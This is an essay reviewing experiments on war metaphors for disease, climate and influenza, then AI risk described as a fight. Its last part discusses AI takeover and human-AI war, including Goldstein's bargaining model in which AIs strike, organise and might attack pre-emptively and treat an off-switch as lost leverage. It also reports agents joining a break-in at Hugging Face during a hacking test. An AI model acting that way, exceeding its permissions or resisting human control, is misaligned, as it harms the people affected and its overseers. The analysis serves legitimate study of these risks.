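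Participants who read the war metaphor or the "brave heroes" version respected the workers less and thought them more interested in pay than in service. Blankshain and colleagues had expected the reverse, since Americans have great confidence in their armed forces. They suggest that the comparison with soldiers may have strengthened the military's position as the highest form of service, making shop workers and nurses look ordinary. But the "brave heroes" version had the same effect without mentioning soldiers, so the war metaphor alone can't explain the result.

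Readers may instead have discounted lavish praise in a text about giving the same people money. The baseline may also have raised respect, because "unwavering support" is hardly neutral. Testing a version that only named the workers would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Addison's battle and Addison's journey

*The Influence of Metaphorical Framing on Emotions and Reasoning* (Roberts and Bolognesi, 2024) compared battle and journey metaphors for COVID-19, as most cancer experiments had done for cancer. In the first week of March 2021, Roberts and Bolognesi recruited 140 people living in the United Kingdom, 70 for each version. Their text, adapted from Steen and colleagues, described COVID-19 striking Addison, the invented city used in the crime experiments. In one version the city was fighting a battle and would "defeat the enemy", and in the other it was navigating the waters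 and would "reach our destination".

Participants rated how strongly they had felt ten emotions while reading. On a scale from 5 to 25, people who read the battle text scored 12.1 on negative feelings such as fear and hostility, against 10.2 for those who read the journey text (d = 0.48, p = .006). They also scored slightly higher on positive feelings such as determination (11.8 against 10.7), but the difference was not significant (p = .09). The battle text may therefore have heightened positive as well as negative emotions.

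Participants gave similar ratings of how much hope, acceptance of the situation and shared responsibility the residents of Addison would feel, whether they read the battle or the journey version. By contrast, the battle version of the story about Joe, the cancer patient, made people expect him to feel slightly more guilt and less peace.

Each participant also suggested one thing residents should do to stop the virus. Two coders, who did not know which text a person had read, sorted the suggestions into relaxed, moderate and extreme. People who read the battle text made more extreme suggestions, such as lockdowns and policing. The difference was barely significant across all three categories (p = .047). It was clearer (p = .015) once the researchers dropped the relaxed category, which had too few answers for the test.

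This is the only COVID-19 experiment described here that supports the fear that war language makes people want harsher rules, and the support is weak. "Lockdown" appeared in 11 suggestions from people who read the battle text and 3 from people who read the journey text, while "stay" and "home" were common in both groups. Roberts and Bolognesi acknowledge that "lockdown" has a military flavour and that the battle text may simply have brought the word to mind. If coders counted "lockdown" as extreme and "stay at home" as moderate, part of the difference between the groups would come from word choice. Britain was also under a national lockdown that week, so people who suggested one were proposing a rule already in force.

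Like the experiments about Joe, this one had no version without a metaphor, so the journey text could have calmed people while the battle text had no effect.

### Fire, curves and firebreaks

Semino had argued that fire metaphors explain contagion better than war metaphors do. *Fighting Fire or Fighting War* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested the two metaphors against each other and against literal wording in an experiment with 551 American adults. Compared with literal wording, war language did little to increase people's precautions against the virus, solidarity, sense of collective responsibility or willingness to share the news story.

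War language did have some advantages over fire language. Its readers felt more positive emotions and saw COVID-19 as a greater threat, and people who reported these feelings were more inclined to take precautions and to feel solidarity. Statisticians call this an indirect effect, because the metaphor influences behaviour through the feelings. Random assignment can show that the metaphor changed the feelings, but not that the feelings changed the behaviour, since people who were already careful might also report a stronger sense of threat.

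The finding on positive emotions is surprising because critics mostly describe war language as frightening. It fits Roberts and Bolognesi's data, in which people who read the battle metaphor seemed to feel more active and determined as well as more upset. So the case for fire metaphors seems to rest on how well they explain contagion, and Tao and colleagues' results give no reason to think that fire metaphors motivate people better than war metaphors.

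*Well-being in the time of COVID-19* (Burnette, Hoyt and colleagues, 2021) compared military metaphors with metaphors about change, such as flattening the curve. According to Roberts and Bolognesi, people who read the change metaphors had stronger intentions to follow health advice, but the result did not hold when the team added a control condition. Schnepf and Christmann cite the paper as evidence that military metaphors do worse, but the failure to repeat the result is a good reason not to treat it as evidence for that.

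Some metaphors describe the restrictions rather than the virus. A firebreak is a strip of cleared land that stops a fire, and a circuit breaker cuts off an electric current before it does damage. In 2020 British politicians used both terms for a short, planned lockdown. Nerlich (2020) traces "firebreak" in Wales to June, when the education minister called the summer break a natural firebreak between school terms. By September Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, was using both terms.

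*Firebreak, circuit break, or water break?* (Pérez-Sobrino and Ibarretxe-Antuñano, 2025) tested four metaphors from media coverage on 203 people in Spain. The metaphors presented COVID-19 measures in terms of a fight, a fire, a machine or water, and the study asked whether each led people to recommend policies that suited it. It also looked for differences by age and gender. The question is useful because calling a measure a firebreak suggests that it has a purpose and an end, whereas describing it as a fight doesn't suggest when it will end. But the study had five conditions, so each group had about 40 people, enough to detect only large differences between any two wordings (around d = 0.6). Dividing the groups by age and gender leaves very few people in each comparison.

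### Whose job the war is

Schnepf and Christmann proposed that "war" had not worked better than "struggle" because people see war as the government's job. If so, war language could lead people to leave the work to the state, which would be unhelpful when much of that work is wearing a mask and staying at home.

They examined this in norming studies, in which people rate words instead of reacting to a message. In late 2020, 237 Germans and 200 Americans placed 15 aspects of the pandemic on a scale from "war" to "struggle". In both countries, people placed government measures, such as extensive restrictions, closer to "war" and individual ones, such as protecting others out of personal responsibility, closer to "struggle". When people rated the two words separately, they again linked "war" more strongly with government responsibility and "struggle" more strongly with individual responsibility.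 They also linked "war" more strongly with threat and the justification of violence.

The association is probably real, since it appeared in both countries and with both kinds of rating. But it shows only what people think of when they compare two words, not whether reading "war against Corona" makes someone feel less responsible. Schnepf and Christmann say that this still needs to be tested in an experiment. Their three experiments did not measure feelings of responsibility. In the closest measure, participants chose an image for the government. Americans who had read about war picked "a tower in battle" somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant (p = .10), and the German answers did not differ either.

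Other teams did ask about responsibility, and found little or no shift. Blankshain and colleagues found that war wording did not change Americans' sense of their duty to avoid spreading the virus. Tao and colleagues found little difference in collective responsibility between war and literal wording. Roberts and Bolognesi found no difference between battle and journey wording in how much responsibility readers expected residents to feel. None of these experiments asked people to divide responsibility between themselves and the state, which would be the most direct test, but a strong shift towards the government should have shown up in some of the answers.

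The theory also doesn't explain why "struggle" did better only among Americans, since Germans and Americans associated the words with responsibility in the same way. In the norming studies, Americans linked uncontrollable events, such as an exponential increase in infections, more with "struggle", while Germans linked them more with "war". American readers of "struggle" thought the virus was spreading faster, and German readers of "war" leaned slightly the same way. Perhaps readers inferred a faster spread from whichever word they associated with uncontrollable events. This explanation fits the results better, but it was also proposed after the fact, and a new experiment would have to test it.

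### Explaining the weak results

The table summarises the main experiments. The last column gives the smallest difference between two groups, in standard deviations, that a study of that size would detect four times out of five. These figures are approximate and assume equal group sizes.

| Study | Participants | Wordings | Result | Detectable effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnepf and Christmann, April 2020 | 174 Americans | Battle, struggle | Battle no better; more support for distancing after "struggle" | 0.42 |
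| Schnepf and Christmann, July 2020 | 476 Germans | War, struggle | No overall difference | 0.26 |
| Schnepf and Christmann, July 2020 | 430 Americans | War, struggle | "Struggle" raised perceived spread and support for restrictions | 0.27 |
| Panzeri and colleagues, June 2020 | 202 Italians | War, plain | No overall difference (3.37 and 3.04 out of 18) | 0.39 |
| Blankshain and colleagues, 2020 | About 1,500 Americans | War, emergency, baseline | No shift on restrictions; war and emergency both lowered respect for workers | 0.18 |
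| Roberts and Bolognesi, March 2021 | 140 UK residents | Battle, journey | Worse mood and possibly stricter proposals after "battle" | 0.47 |
| Tao and colleagues, published 2024 | 551 Americans | War, fire, plain | Little advantage over plain; more threat and positive emotion than fire | 0.29 |

Researchers have suggested several reasons why war language had so little effect, one being that the comparison words were too close in meaning to war words, since people can also struggle against an enemy. This could explain Schnepf and Christmann's German result, but it isn't a general explanation, because Panzeri and colleagues and Tao and colleagues compared war language with plain language and still found little effect. Germans also saw a sharper contrast between "war" and "struggle" than Americans did in the norming studies, yet only the Americans responded differently to the two words.

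Low statistical power is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The enemy message about bowel cancer had an effect of 0.29, and the later crime experiments found effects nearer 0.2. Most of the COVID-19 studies would often have missed effects of that size. Only the survey by Blankshain and colleagues was large enough to detect them reliably, and it tested a single phrase. The studies therefore rule out large effects on support for restrictions, but not small ones. None of them could detect a shift of one or two percentage points, which could matter to a government trying to persuade millions of people. But low power can't explain why "struggle" did significantly better than "war" in the American samples.

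Opinions may also have been too fixed for the wording to change them. Blankshain and colleagues favour this explanation because the wording had no effect on support for restrictions, where the parties disagreed sharply, but did affect respect for essential workers, where they disagreed less. Panzeri and colleagues discuss an older idea that leads to the same prediction, which is that people use metaphors to understand unfamiliar subjects, so a metaphor loses its effect once they know the subject. By the summer of 2020 everyone knew something about lockdowns. But fixed opinions can't fully explain the results, since American support for restrictions still differed between the "struggle" and "war" wordings in July, when the issue was thoroughly partisan.

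Panzeri and colleagues gave each reader of the war texts at least 24 war expressions, many more than the crime experiments used, and still found no overall effect. That counts against the idea that one noun was too little to have an effect. One short text may still be too little, however, and nobody has randomly assigned people to weeks of war talk, so we don't know what a sustained campaign would do.

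The experiments also can't rule out that constant exposure to war language outside the study masked the effect of the wording inside it, a possibility Hauser and Schwarz had raised about cancer. Even participants who read the text without war language had been hearing about fronts and enemies for months. The German result is slight evidence against this, since Germany's president had publicly rejected the metaphor, but Germans also heard speeches by other countries' leaders.

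Researchers could remove most of this exposure by describing an outbreak of an invented disease, about which readers have no settled opinions and have heard no speeches. If such a study compared war language with both plain wording and a rival metaphor, and had a thousand or more people in each group, it could also detect small effects that the pandemic experiments would have missed. It would not show whether any effect lasts once people have had time to learn about the disease for themselves.

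## Climate change and influenza: experiments where war language raised concern

The COVID-19 experiments tested war language on people who already knew about the virus and mostly had firm opinions about it. War language has a better chance of raising concern about climate change and seasonal influenza, because many people accept that both are real without treating either as urgent. Several experiments suggest that describing them as enemies can make them seem more urgent, and these experiments are the best evidence for using war language.

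### War, race or issue

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, had Americans read a short invented news article about their country's efforts to reduce carbon emissions. One version described a war against climate change, another described a race against it, and a control version referred to "the issue of climate change". The time scale also varied. Some readers were told that the country aimed to cut emissions by 2025 and would face the consequences of failure within 10 years, while others were given a target of 2115 and a period of 100 years. About 3,000 people took part online, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*.

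People who read about a war against climate change saw it as more urgent and more risky than people who read about a race, and they were more willing to change their behaviour to save energy. They also agreed more with the evidence that global warming is real and that humans cause it. The war metaphor had this advantage at both time scales, which is useful to campaigners because people easily ignore a danger a century away.

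The researchers suggest that war reminds people of death, destruction and struggle, which makes readers want to avoid defeat. Losing a race usually means losing only a prize. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* reports similar research on natural disasters, in which people forecast more damage when a text described a flood or hurricane as an antagonist than when it used literal wording or compared the disaster to a vehicle. Describing a threat as an opponent seems to make it look more dangerous, even when the threat is not an agent.

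The control group's answers weaken the case for war language, because they tended to fall between those of the war readers and the race readers. Part of the gap may therefore come from the race wording making climate change seem less serious. The results are a good reason to prefer "war" to "race", but a weaker reason to add war language to a plain article. The Conversation nevertheless recommended that communicators "bring out the big guns" and did not mention the control group's answers.

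The control article also contained milder facts. The war article told Americans to "kill the problems" of air pollution and "the destruction of natural resources", and called the effort a "deadly battle". The control article referred to resolving the problems, to "the use of natural resources" and to an "important issue". A reader might feel more urgency on learning that resources are being destroyed, even without the war language. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had raised the same objection to the control wording in the crime experiments.

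If the three groups were equal, about 1,000 people read each wording. A study that size can detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, so a statistically significant gain may be small.

More alarming words do not reliably raise concern outside the laboratory either. The Conversation's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024) describes a large survey in which phrases such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" did not help and may have hurt. Americans were more familiar with "climate change" and "global warming", and more concerned about them. The survey does not contradict the experiment, because a whole article about a war gives readers more to think about than a two-word label. But it suggests that replacing a familiar phrase with a more alarming one may backfire.

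Metaphors that don't involve fighting can also work better than plain wording. In research by Kaitlin Raimi, Paul Stern and Alexander Maki, also described in The Conversation, people who read a comparison of climate change to a medical disease were more likely to accept the scientific account of climate change's causes and consequences than people who read another analogy or none.

### Republicans alarmed, Democrats persuaded

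Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, adapted the war article and the plain one to test whether fear or anger explains the effect. Their final sample was 63 Democrats and 63 Republicans recruited online. Participants answered questions about their fear, anger and support for climate action before and after reading one of the two articles.

On the fear questionnaire, which runs from 8 to 48, scores rose from 11.7 to 13.6 among readers of the war-worded article and from 12.0 to 12.8 among readers of the plain one. Only the rise among readers of the war-worded article was significant. The paper's abstract states that the war wording induced fear in both parties, but the rise was significant among Republicans (p = .02) and not among Democrats (p = .28). Anger fell after both articles.

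Support for climate action, on a scale from 7 to 42, rose from 28.9 to 29.6 among people who read the war version and fell from 29.4 to 29.2 among those who read the plain version. Nearly all of the gain came from Democrats. Republicans who read the war version became more afraid, but their support barely changed (p = .69).

Gaele and colleagues conclude that Republicans are not indifferent to climate change and that something else keeps their support low. Their beliefs about its cause may be one reason. In this sample, 43% of Republicans and no Democrats denied that recent climate change is real and mainly caused by humans. Someone who doubts that emissions cause extreme weather can be frightened by a forecast of storms and disease and still see no point in cutting emissions.

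Another possible explanation is the proposed remedies. The questionnaire asked about measures such as fuel standards, an international agreement and boycotts. Republicans were most willing to reduce their own carbon footprint (3.7 out of 6) and rated boycotts lowest (2.4). Calling the problem a war does not make a disliked policy more attractive, and it may suggest more government action. Conservatives can change their minds about the environment, though. In a study by Matthew Baldwin and Joris Lammers, described in The Conversation, their environmental attitudes became more favourable after they read messages that looked back to the country's less polluted past.

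Fear does not explain the Democrats' response either. Their support rose although their fear did not rise significantly, and across the whole sample fear did not predict support. Gaele and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say why the metaphor worked on Democrats.

Something other than the metaphor may have raised readers' concern. To make the war article more frightening, the researchers added exclamation marks and the sentence "We must keep the enemy away from us!" They also removed the target date, "by the year 2025", from the plain article but kept it in the war article, so only readers of the war article saw a deadline.

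The statistical evidence is also fragile. After reading, the two groups did not differ significantly in fear (p = .41). For support, the proper test compares how much each group changed. The changes differed by 0.95 points, which was not significant at the usual .05 level (p < .10). The contrast between the parties has stronger statistical support, but only 31 Democrats and 32 Republicans read the war article, so the study could easily have missed a modest change among Republicans.

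### No effect in Zagreb

Hinić (2023) ran a larger Croatian experiment for a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, *Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena* ("The influence of the war metaphor and time limit on the perception of climate change"). Hinić gave 310 people one of four texts, which called climate change either a war or a "problem" and gave either 10 or 100 years to solve it. Neither the metaphor nor the deadline significantly changed how urgent, worrying or solvable people found the problem, or how willing they were to change their behaviour.

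The thesis has not been through a journal's peer review, and its participants were a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach. But the fact that it is a thesis is also a reason to take it seriously. Journals prefer positive results, while students have to hand in whatever they find, so theses are one of the few places where null results appear.

About 155 people read each wording, enough to detect a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. A study of this size would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is common in this field, more often than not, so the result counts against a large gain from war language but is compatible with a small one. The study also compared war with plain wording, where the American experiments found the smaller difference. Many Croatians remember the war of the 1990s, so the word may affect them differently, though it's hard to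 guess in which direction.

Flusberg and Thibodeau (2023), in *Why is Mother Earth on Life Support?*, acknowledge that there are few large, systematic and replicable experiments on environmental metaphors, and this is true of war metaphors for climate change. The University of Oslo's *How public awareness campaigns can affect our thoughts* describes another online experiment, in which a researcher named O'Dowd divided 500 people between climate campaigns that used war metaphors and campaigns about life in the sea. The campaigns differed in their pictures as well as their words, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of war language.

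### Influenza as an army and as a weed

The influenza experiments are more consistent. Scherer, Scherer and Fagerlin (2015), in *Getting Ahead of Illness*, described the flu to some people literally, as a virus, and to others as a beast, a riot, an army or a weed. They ran one study with 167 psychology students and two online, with 300 and 301 people. In all three, people who read a metaphor were more willing to get vaccinated.

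In the second study, the gain appeared only among people who sometimes had a flu vaccination. This makes sense, since those who always or never do have little left to decide. It is also encouraging for health services, because a campaign has the best chance of persuading people who are vaccinated only occasionally.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker. In the two online studies, participants could take the small step of asking for an e-mail reminder to get vaccinated, but the effect of the metaphors on these requests was unclear. The studies did not check who was later vaccinated.

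This is better evidence for using metaphors in general than for using war metaphors. An army belongs to war, and a beast or a riot is at least violent, but a weed is merely unwanted. All four make an invisible virus into something concrete and unpleasant, which may be enough to explain the result. If the 300 people in the second study were split evenly among the five descriptions, 60 read each one, too few to show whether the army did better than the weed unless the difference was about half a standard deviation or more. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 readers for each description.

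Fear does not seem to have caused the gain. The metaphors did not significantly change how likely or severe people thought the flu was, how they felt, how much control they thought they had or how well they understood the disease. This fits poorly with the idea that an enemy motivates people by making them afraid of defeat. The gain remains unexplained, since the researchers had measured everything they expected to explain it.

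Metaphors for vaccines have done less well than metaphors for disease. Flusberg, Mackey and Semino (2024), in *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, gave 301 Americans answers to common questions about vaccines, written either with explanatory metaphors or literally. Attitudes to vaccines improved slightly and about equally in both groups, but people who read the metaphors wrote longer answers when asked how they would explain the matter to a friend. The experiment took place in June 2022, after two years of bitter argument about COVID-19 vaccines, so many participants may already have had fixed opinions.

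### The sun as an enemy

Landau, Arndt and Cameron (2018), in *Do metaphors in health messages work?*, tested a message about skin cancer that presented the sun as an enemy. Some participants read that the sun "is out to get you", beside a picture of a sun with a menacing face, while others read a plain message of the same length. Hauser and Schwarz cite this work as showing that describing the sun as hostile makes people more willing to wear sunscreen, but the results are less favourable than that.

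In the first experiment, 169 people on Mechanical Turk rated how much the thought of fights and attackers frightened them before they read about skin cancer. On average, the enemy message did not change how worried they were about the disease. Compared with the plain message, it made people who greatly feared enemies more worried and people who feared them little less worried. It also made those with little fear less willing to protect themselves, and it did not make the fearful more willing. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite for people with little fear, but the rest of the analysis requires a decrease. The enemy metaphor seems to have reminded confident people of something they thought they could handle.

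In the second experiment, 179 students also read a message that described sunscreen either as a suit of armour or in plain terms.

| Sun described as | Sunscreen described as | Worry if not using protection (1–7) | Intention to use sunscreen (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Armour | 4.89 | 2.60 |
| Enemy | Plain product | 4.23 | 2.08 |
| Health hazard | Armour | 4.51 | 2.50 |
| Health hazard | Plain product | 5.05 | 2.55 |

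The version that described the sun as an enemy but the sunscreen in ordinary terms did worst, scoring about half a standard deviation below the entirely plain version on intentions (p = .02). Landau and colleagues suggest that ordinary lotion seems inadequate against a malevolent attacker. Describing the lotion as armour removed this disadvantage, but the version with both metaphors did no better than the plain one.

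The third experiment tested 174 adults at beaches, parks and fairgrounds in central California in summer. This time the metaphor described sunscreen, hats, sleeves and sunglasses as a team of superheroes. Among people who feared enemies, a message that mixed metaphor with plain wording lowered worry, intentions and the price they would pay for a bottle of sunscreen. Matching metaphors again did no better than matching plain text. People with little fear of enemies did not respond to the wording, so the drop in the first experiment did not recur. Each message had only 40 to 47 readers, which is few for an analysis that also depends on how fearful each reader was.

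Landau and colleagues start from the established view in health communication that worry leads people to act only if they also believe the recommended action will deal with the danger. This would also explain the Republicans' response in the climate experiment, where the war article frightened them without convincing them that the proposed policies were the solution.

### Whether the action has to look like fighting

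Together with the finding that enemy language made people less willing to limit habits that raise the risk of cancer, these results suggest that war language motivates people when the action asked of them resembles an attack or a defence. Vaccination prepares the body's defences and sunscreen can be seen as protection, but eating less red meat doesn't resemble attacking or defending.

The climate experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that war language discourages self-limiting behaviour, because saving energy is largely self-limiting, and the war readers were more willing to do it than the race readers. The article they read may explain this, since it made using less electricity part of the battle. It described a campaign to reduce the country's carbon footprint, called for the whole country to be "recruited", and listed lower personal energy use among the means. Readers would also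 know the precedent of wartime rationing. If this is right, an action need not look like fighting, provided that the message explains how it helps to defeat the enemy.

But matching the action to the metaphor may only prevent harm. In the sunscreen experiments, as in the cancer research, consistent war language did no better than plain wording. Only the influenza studies found that metaphors clearly did better than literal wording, and one of those metaphors was a weed, so the benefit may not be specific to war language.

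Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2018), in *War metaphors in public discourse*, argue that the effects of war metaphors depend so much on context that blanket verdicts for or against them are misguided. One testable version of this claim is that war metaphors work better when the requested action fits the idea of fighting. An experiment could give people an article about climate change written in either war language or equally grave plain language, then ask half of each group to do something active, such as insulating their homes, and the other half to give something up, such as a flight. If the fit matters, war language should have a larger advantage over plain language for insulation than for flights, and adding a sentence that explains how cancelling a flight hurts the enemy should narrow the difference.

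## AI risk described as a fight

When psychologists called climate change or influenza an enemy, their readers presumably knew that neither one wanted anything. Many people who worry about misaligned AI think that such a system could have aims, make plans and work around anyone who tried to stop it, so they may mean talk of a fight as a literal forecast. Whether the language misleads therefore depends partly on whether that forecast is right, a question that did not arise for tumours.

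### Losing to a superintelligence

Some of the bluntest recent fight language about AI is used for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. According to the publisher's description, sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that put them "in conflict with us", a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) "would crush us", and the "contest wouldn't even be close." The description is marketing, but the book's sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and its online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists "How could AI beat humanity in a fight?" among the questions the chapter covers.

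This is the language of defeat more than of war. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Such an opponent has no need to hate anyone. The British publisher of Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes superintelligence as a "global suicide bomb" and says the two men want an immediate halt to its development. In that image the machine is a weapon that the people building it would set off.

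Someone who pictures a fight will want to prepare for it or will give up, while someone who pictures a bomb will want nobody to build it. Only the last of these responses matches what Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) uses neither image and states their thesis as the claim that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it. A reviewer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, thought the thesis unproven, partly because the book cannot settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. "We'd Lose" assumes that it would.

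Holden Karnofsky had used the word "defeat" earlier, in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* on Cold Takes, but for a more ordinary kind of defeat. He argued in familiar military terms that AIs no cleverer than people could still come to outnumber them and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated.

Journalists use the word "war" more freely. Peter McCormack titled his interview with the campaigner Andrea Miotti *Andrea Miotti - The War Against AI Has Begun*, though much of the summary beneath the headline is about a handful of companies pushing towards a point of no return.

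Other comparisons rank AI among serious dangers without describing what the danger would be like. In 2023, researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Nuclear war is a real war, but it would be fought between human states, and people don't generally think of the warheads as the enemy.

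*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The word "pace" suits a company that intends to keep building, since runners who pace themselves still mean to finish, and it implies much less than a halt.

### Tools, assistants and very few thieves

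Most Americans did not use a war metaphor when researchers asked them to describe AI. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about a thousand Americans in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works. They checked that the samples matched the population. Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into twenty dominant metaphors.

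The most common images of AI were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). None of the twenty was an enemy or a war. The closest was a thief, which 57 people chose (0.5%), mostly because they thought AI copies people's work or takes their jobs. A few of the milder images had some menace. The robot group included a mention of the Terminator, and one person compared AI to a tame wolf.

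This is weaker evidence against war language than it looks. The question was about how AI works, not what could go wrong, so someone who feared extinction could honestly answer "a search engine". About a tenth of the answers fitted none of the twenty groups, and a few of those could have described AI as an enemy. The answers are also more than two years old.

The trend over those months may matter more to campaigners. The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34% and a measure of warmth by 41%, while a measure of competence fell by 8%. "Friend", "teacher" and "assistant" became more common, and "computer" and "search engine" became rarer. People who gave warmer metaphors also trusted AI more and were more willing to use it. Cheng and her co-authors do not claim that the metaphors cause the trust, since each person answered everything in one sitting and people who already trust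 AI may describe it kindly.

This trend could make it either harder or easier to see AI as an enemy. A public that thinks of AI as a helpful assistant may find the word "enemy" absurd, as confident readers seem to have done when a skin cancer message told them the sun was out to get them. But it is easier to imagine a friend turning on you than a search engine, so if people increasingly see AI as human-like, they may more readily believe that it has intentions, including bad ones.

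### Fear of AI and support for military AI

A January 2026 survey suggests that people who worry about AI do not necessarily want less of it. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated four risks of AI: unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

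The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people who saw more risk would support military AI less. They found the opposite. Each extra point on the seven-point risk scale was associated with 0.10 points more support (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.12), after adjusting for other attitudes and for age, sex and education. The association is small. Someone at the top of the risk scale would score about 0.6 points higher on support than someone at the bottom, compared with 2.7 points for the same difference in perceived benefits. But it was fairly consistent across countries, and it also held for the fully autonomous lethal system, the least popular use in every country.

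Jungherr and colleagues suggest that a security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to make itself safer frightens others into arming, may explain why people who rate AI as risky show more support for military AI. A person who thinks AI is dangerously powerful, and expects rival countries to use it, may want their own army to have it first. They also suggest that people who rate AI as risky may simply think it is important. A third possibility is that some respondents tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Confidence in the international order also went with more support for military AI, again contrary to prediction, and a habit of agreeing would produce both results.

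The survey measured everything at one time, so it shows a correlation between fear of AI and support for arming with it, but cannot show that the fear causes the support. Neither the survey nor the metaphor study varied the wording, so neither can show the effect of describing AI risk as a fight.

### The case for a literal war

Goldstein defines war as a large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal. A conflict with AI could meet that definition and so literally be a war. He considers AI with goals that conflict with humanity's, the ability to anticipate what others will do, and roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, while much stronger ones would have no reason to treat the conflict as a contest, a case he compares to people stepping on anthills. By this standard, the side effect that Soares describes would not be a war.

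Such AIs would not need a state. Goldstein imagines them first going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pooling money and organising mutual protection. They might also fight a civil war inside an existing country, especially one with a weak government.

He then asks why the two sides would fight, since war destroys things that both want. He answers with the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in international relations. If humans and AIs dispute resources worth 1, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, then each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any settlement that gives humans between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore leaves both sides better off than war would.

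In general, if humans would win with probability *p* and war would destroy a fraction *d*, the acceptable human shares run from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The width of that range is exactly *d*, so the more a war would destroy, the more room there is for a deal. (Goldstein's paper prints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which in this example would leave no range at all.)

Peace fails in this model when the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. If humans and AIs each think they have a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 from war. Together they expect 1.12, more than the whole pot, so no settlement can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI because test scores do not translate into odds of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and developers cannot read a system's plans from its inner workings. People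 may also assume that AIs will always obey, and so be certain they would win.

The second problem is trust. If AIs are getting stronger, humans can foresee that any bargain struck today will later look too generous to humans, and that the AIs will want to renegotiate. Humans then have a motive to attack early, and the AIs may anticipate this and attack first. Goldstein cites Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 as a human example. Some of the terms people would most want in a deal make this worse. A working off-switch gives power to whoever controls it, so an AI that accepts one has already given up much of its bargaining position.

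His third cause concerns how bad a war would get. Human armies sometimes limit a war because each has something the other could hit in return. In his example game, both sides get 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best when both show restraint, but restraint is risky for a side that doesn't trust the other to do the same. Rivers, borders and the line between soldiers and civilians help human enemies coordinate on limits. AIs may have no civilians or territory for humans to spare, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

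Goldstein's proposals are mostly diplomatic. He wants better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and trade between humans and AIs under property and contract rights. He also considers giving AIs political rights or a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. War language in the cancer and drug campaigns mostly suggested attack, but when a war might be real and the opponent could bargain, the literature on war gives at least as much attention to avoiding it as to attack.

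Goldstein's second cause of war, that AIs' power could jump suddenly, weakens his own argument, which applies only while AIs are neither much weaker nor much stronger than humanity. If he is right about the jumps, the period for bargaining might be short, and the deals he proposes would need to be ready before it began.

### The case for a faulty machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, comparable to electricity or the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. They argue that an AI's power depends on what people connect it to, so they focus on limiting that power through restricted access, monitoring, fail-safes and audits. The opposing camp tries instead to make very powerful systems safe by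 shaping their aims.

They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero but research could find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement today could reveal whether one will happen. They also doubt that a reckless system would reach a position of influence. In their view, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to hurry would fail its first trials, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They see a system that only pretended to be safe as a harder problem, but still one of engineering, and expect AI to help detect the deception.

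In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, according to an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR. This fits part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since the behaviour appeared in a test rather than in a power station. But the test did not contain the behaviour, and their argument depends on AI being able to fail safely in tests.

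*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disputes six theses of *AI as Normal Technology*, including the claim that control can reduce the risk sufficiently without aligned aims. It also objects to setting a risk aside because it is speculative. That objection seems fair, because a 2% chance of an asteroid impact is a reason to look harder and perhaps to prepare, but it does not show that the probability of harm from AI is high.

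### How the dangers differ

The table compares the four dangers on the features that would make one an enemy in more than name.

| | Cancer | Illegal drugs | A virus | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
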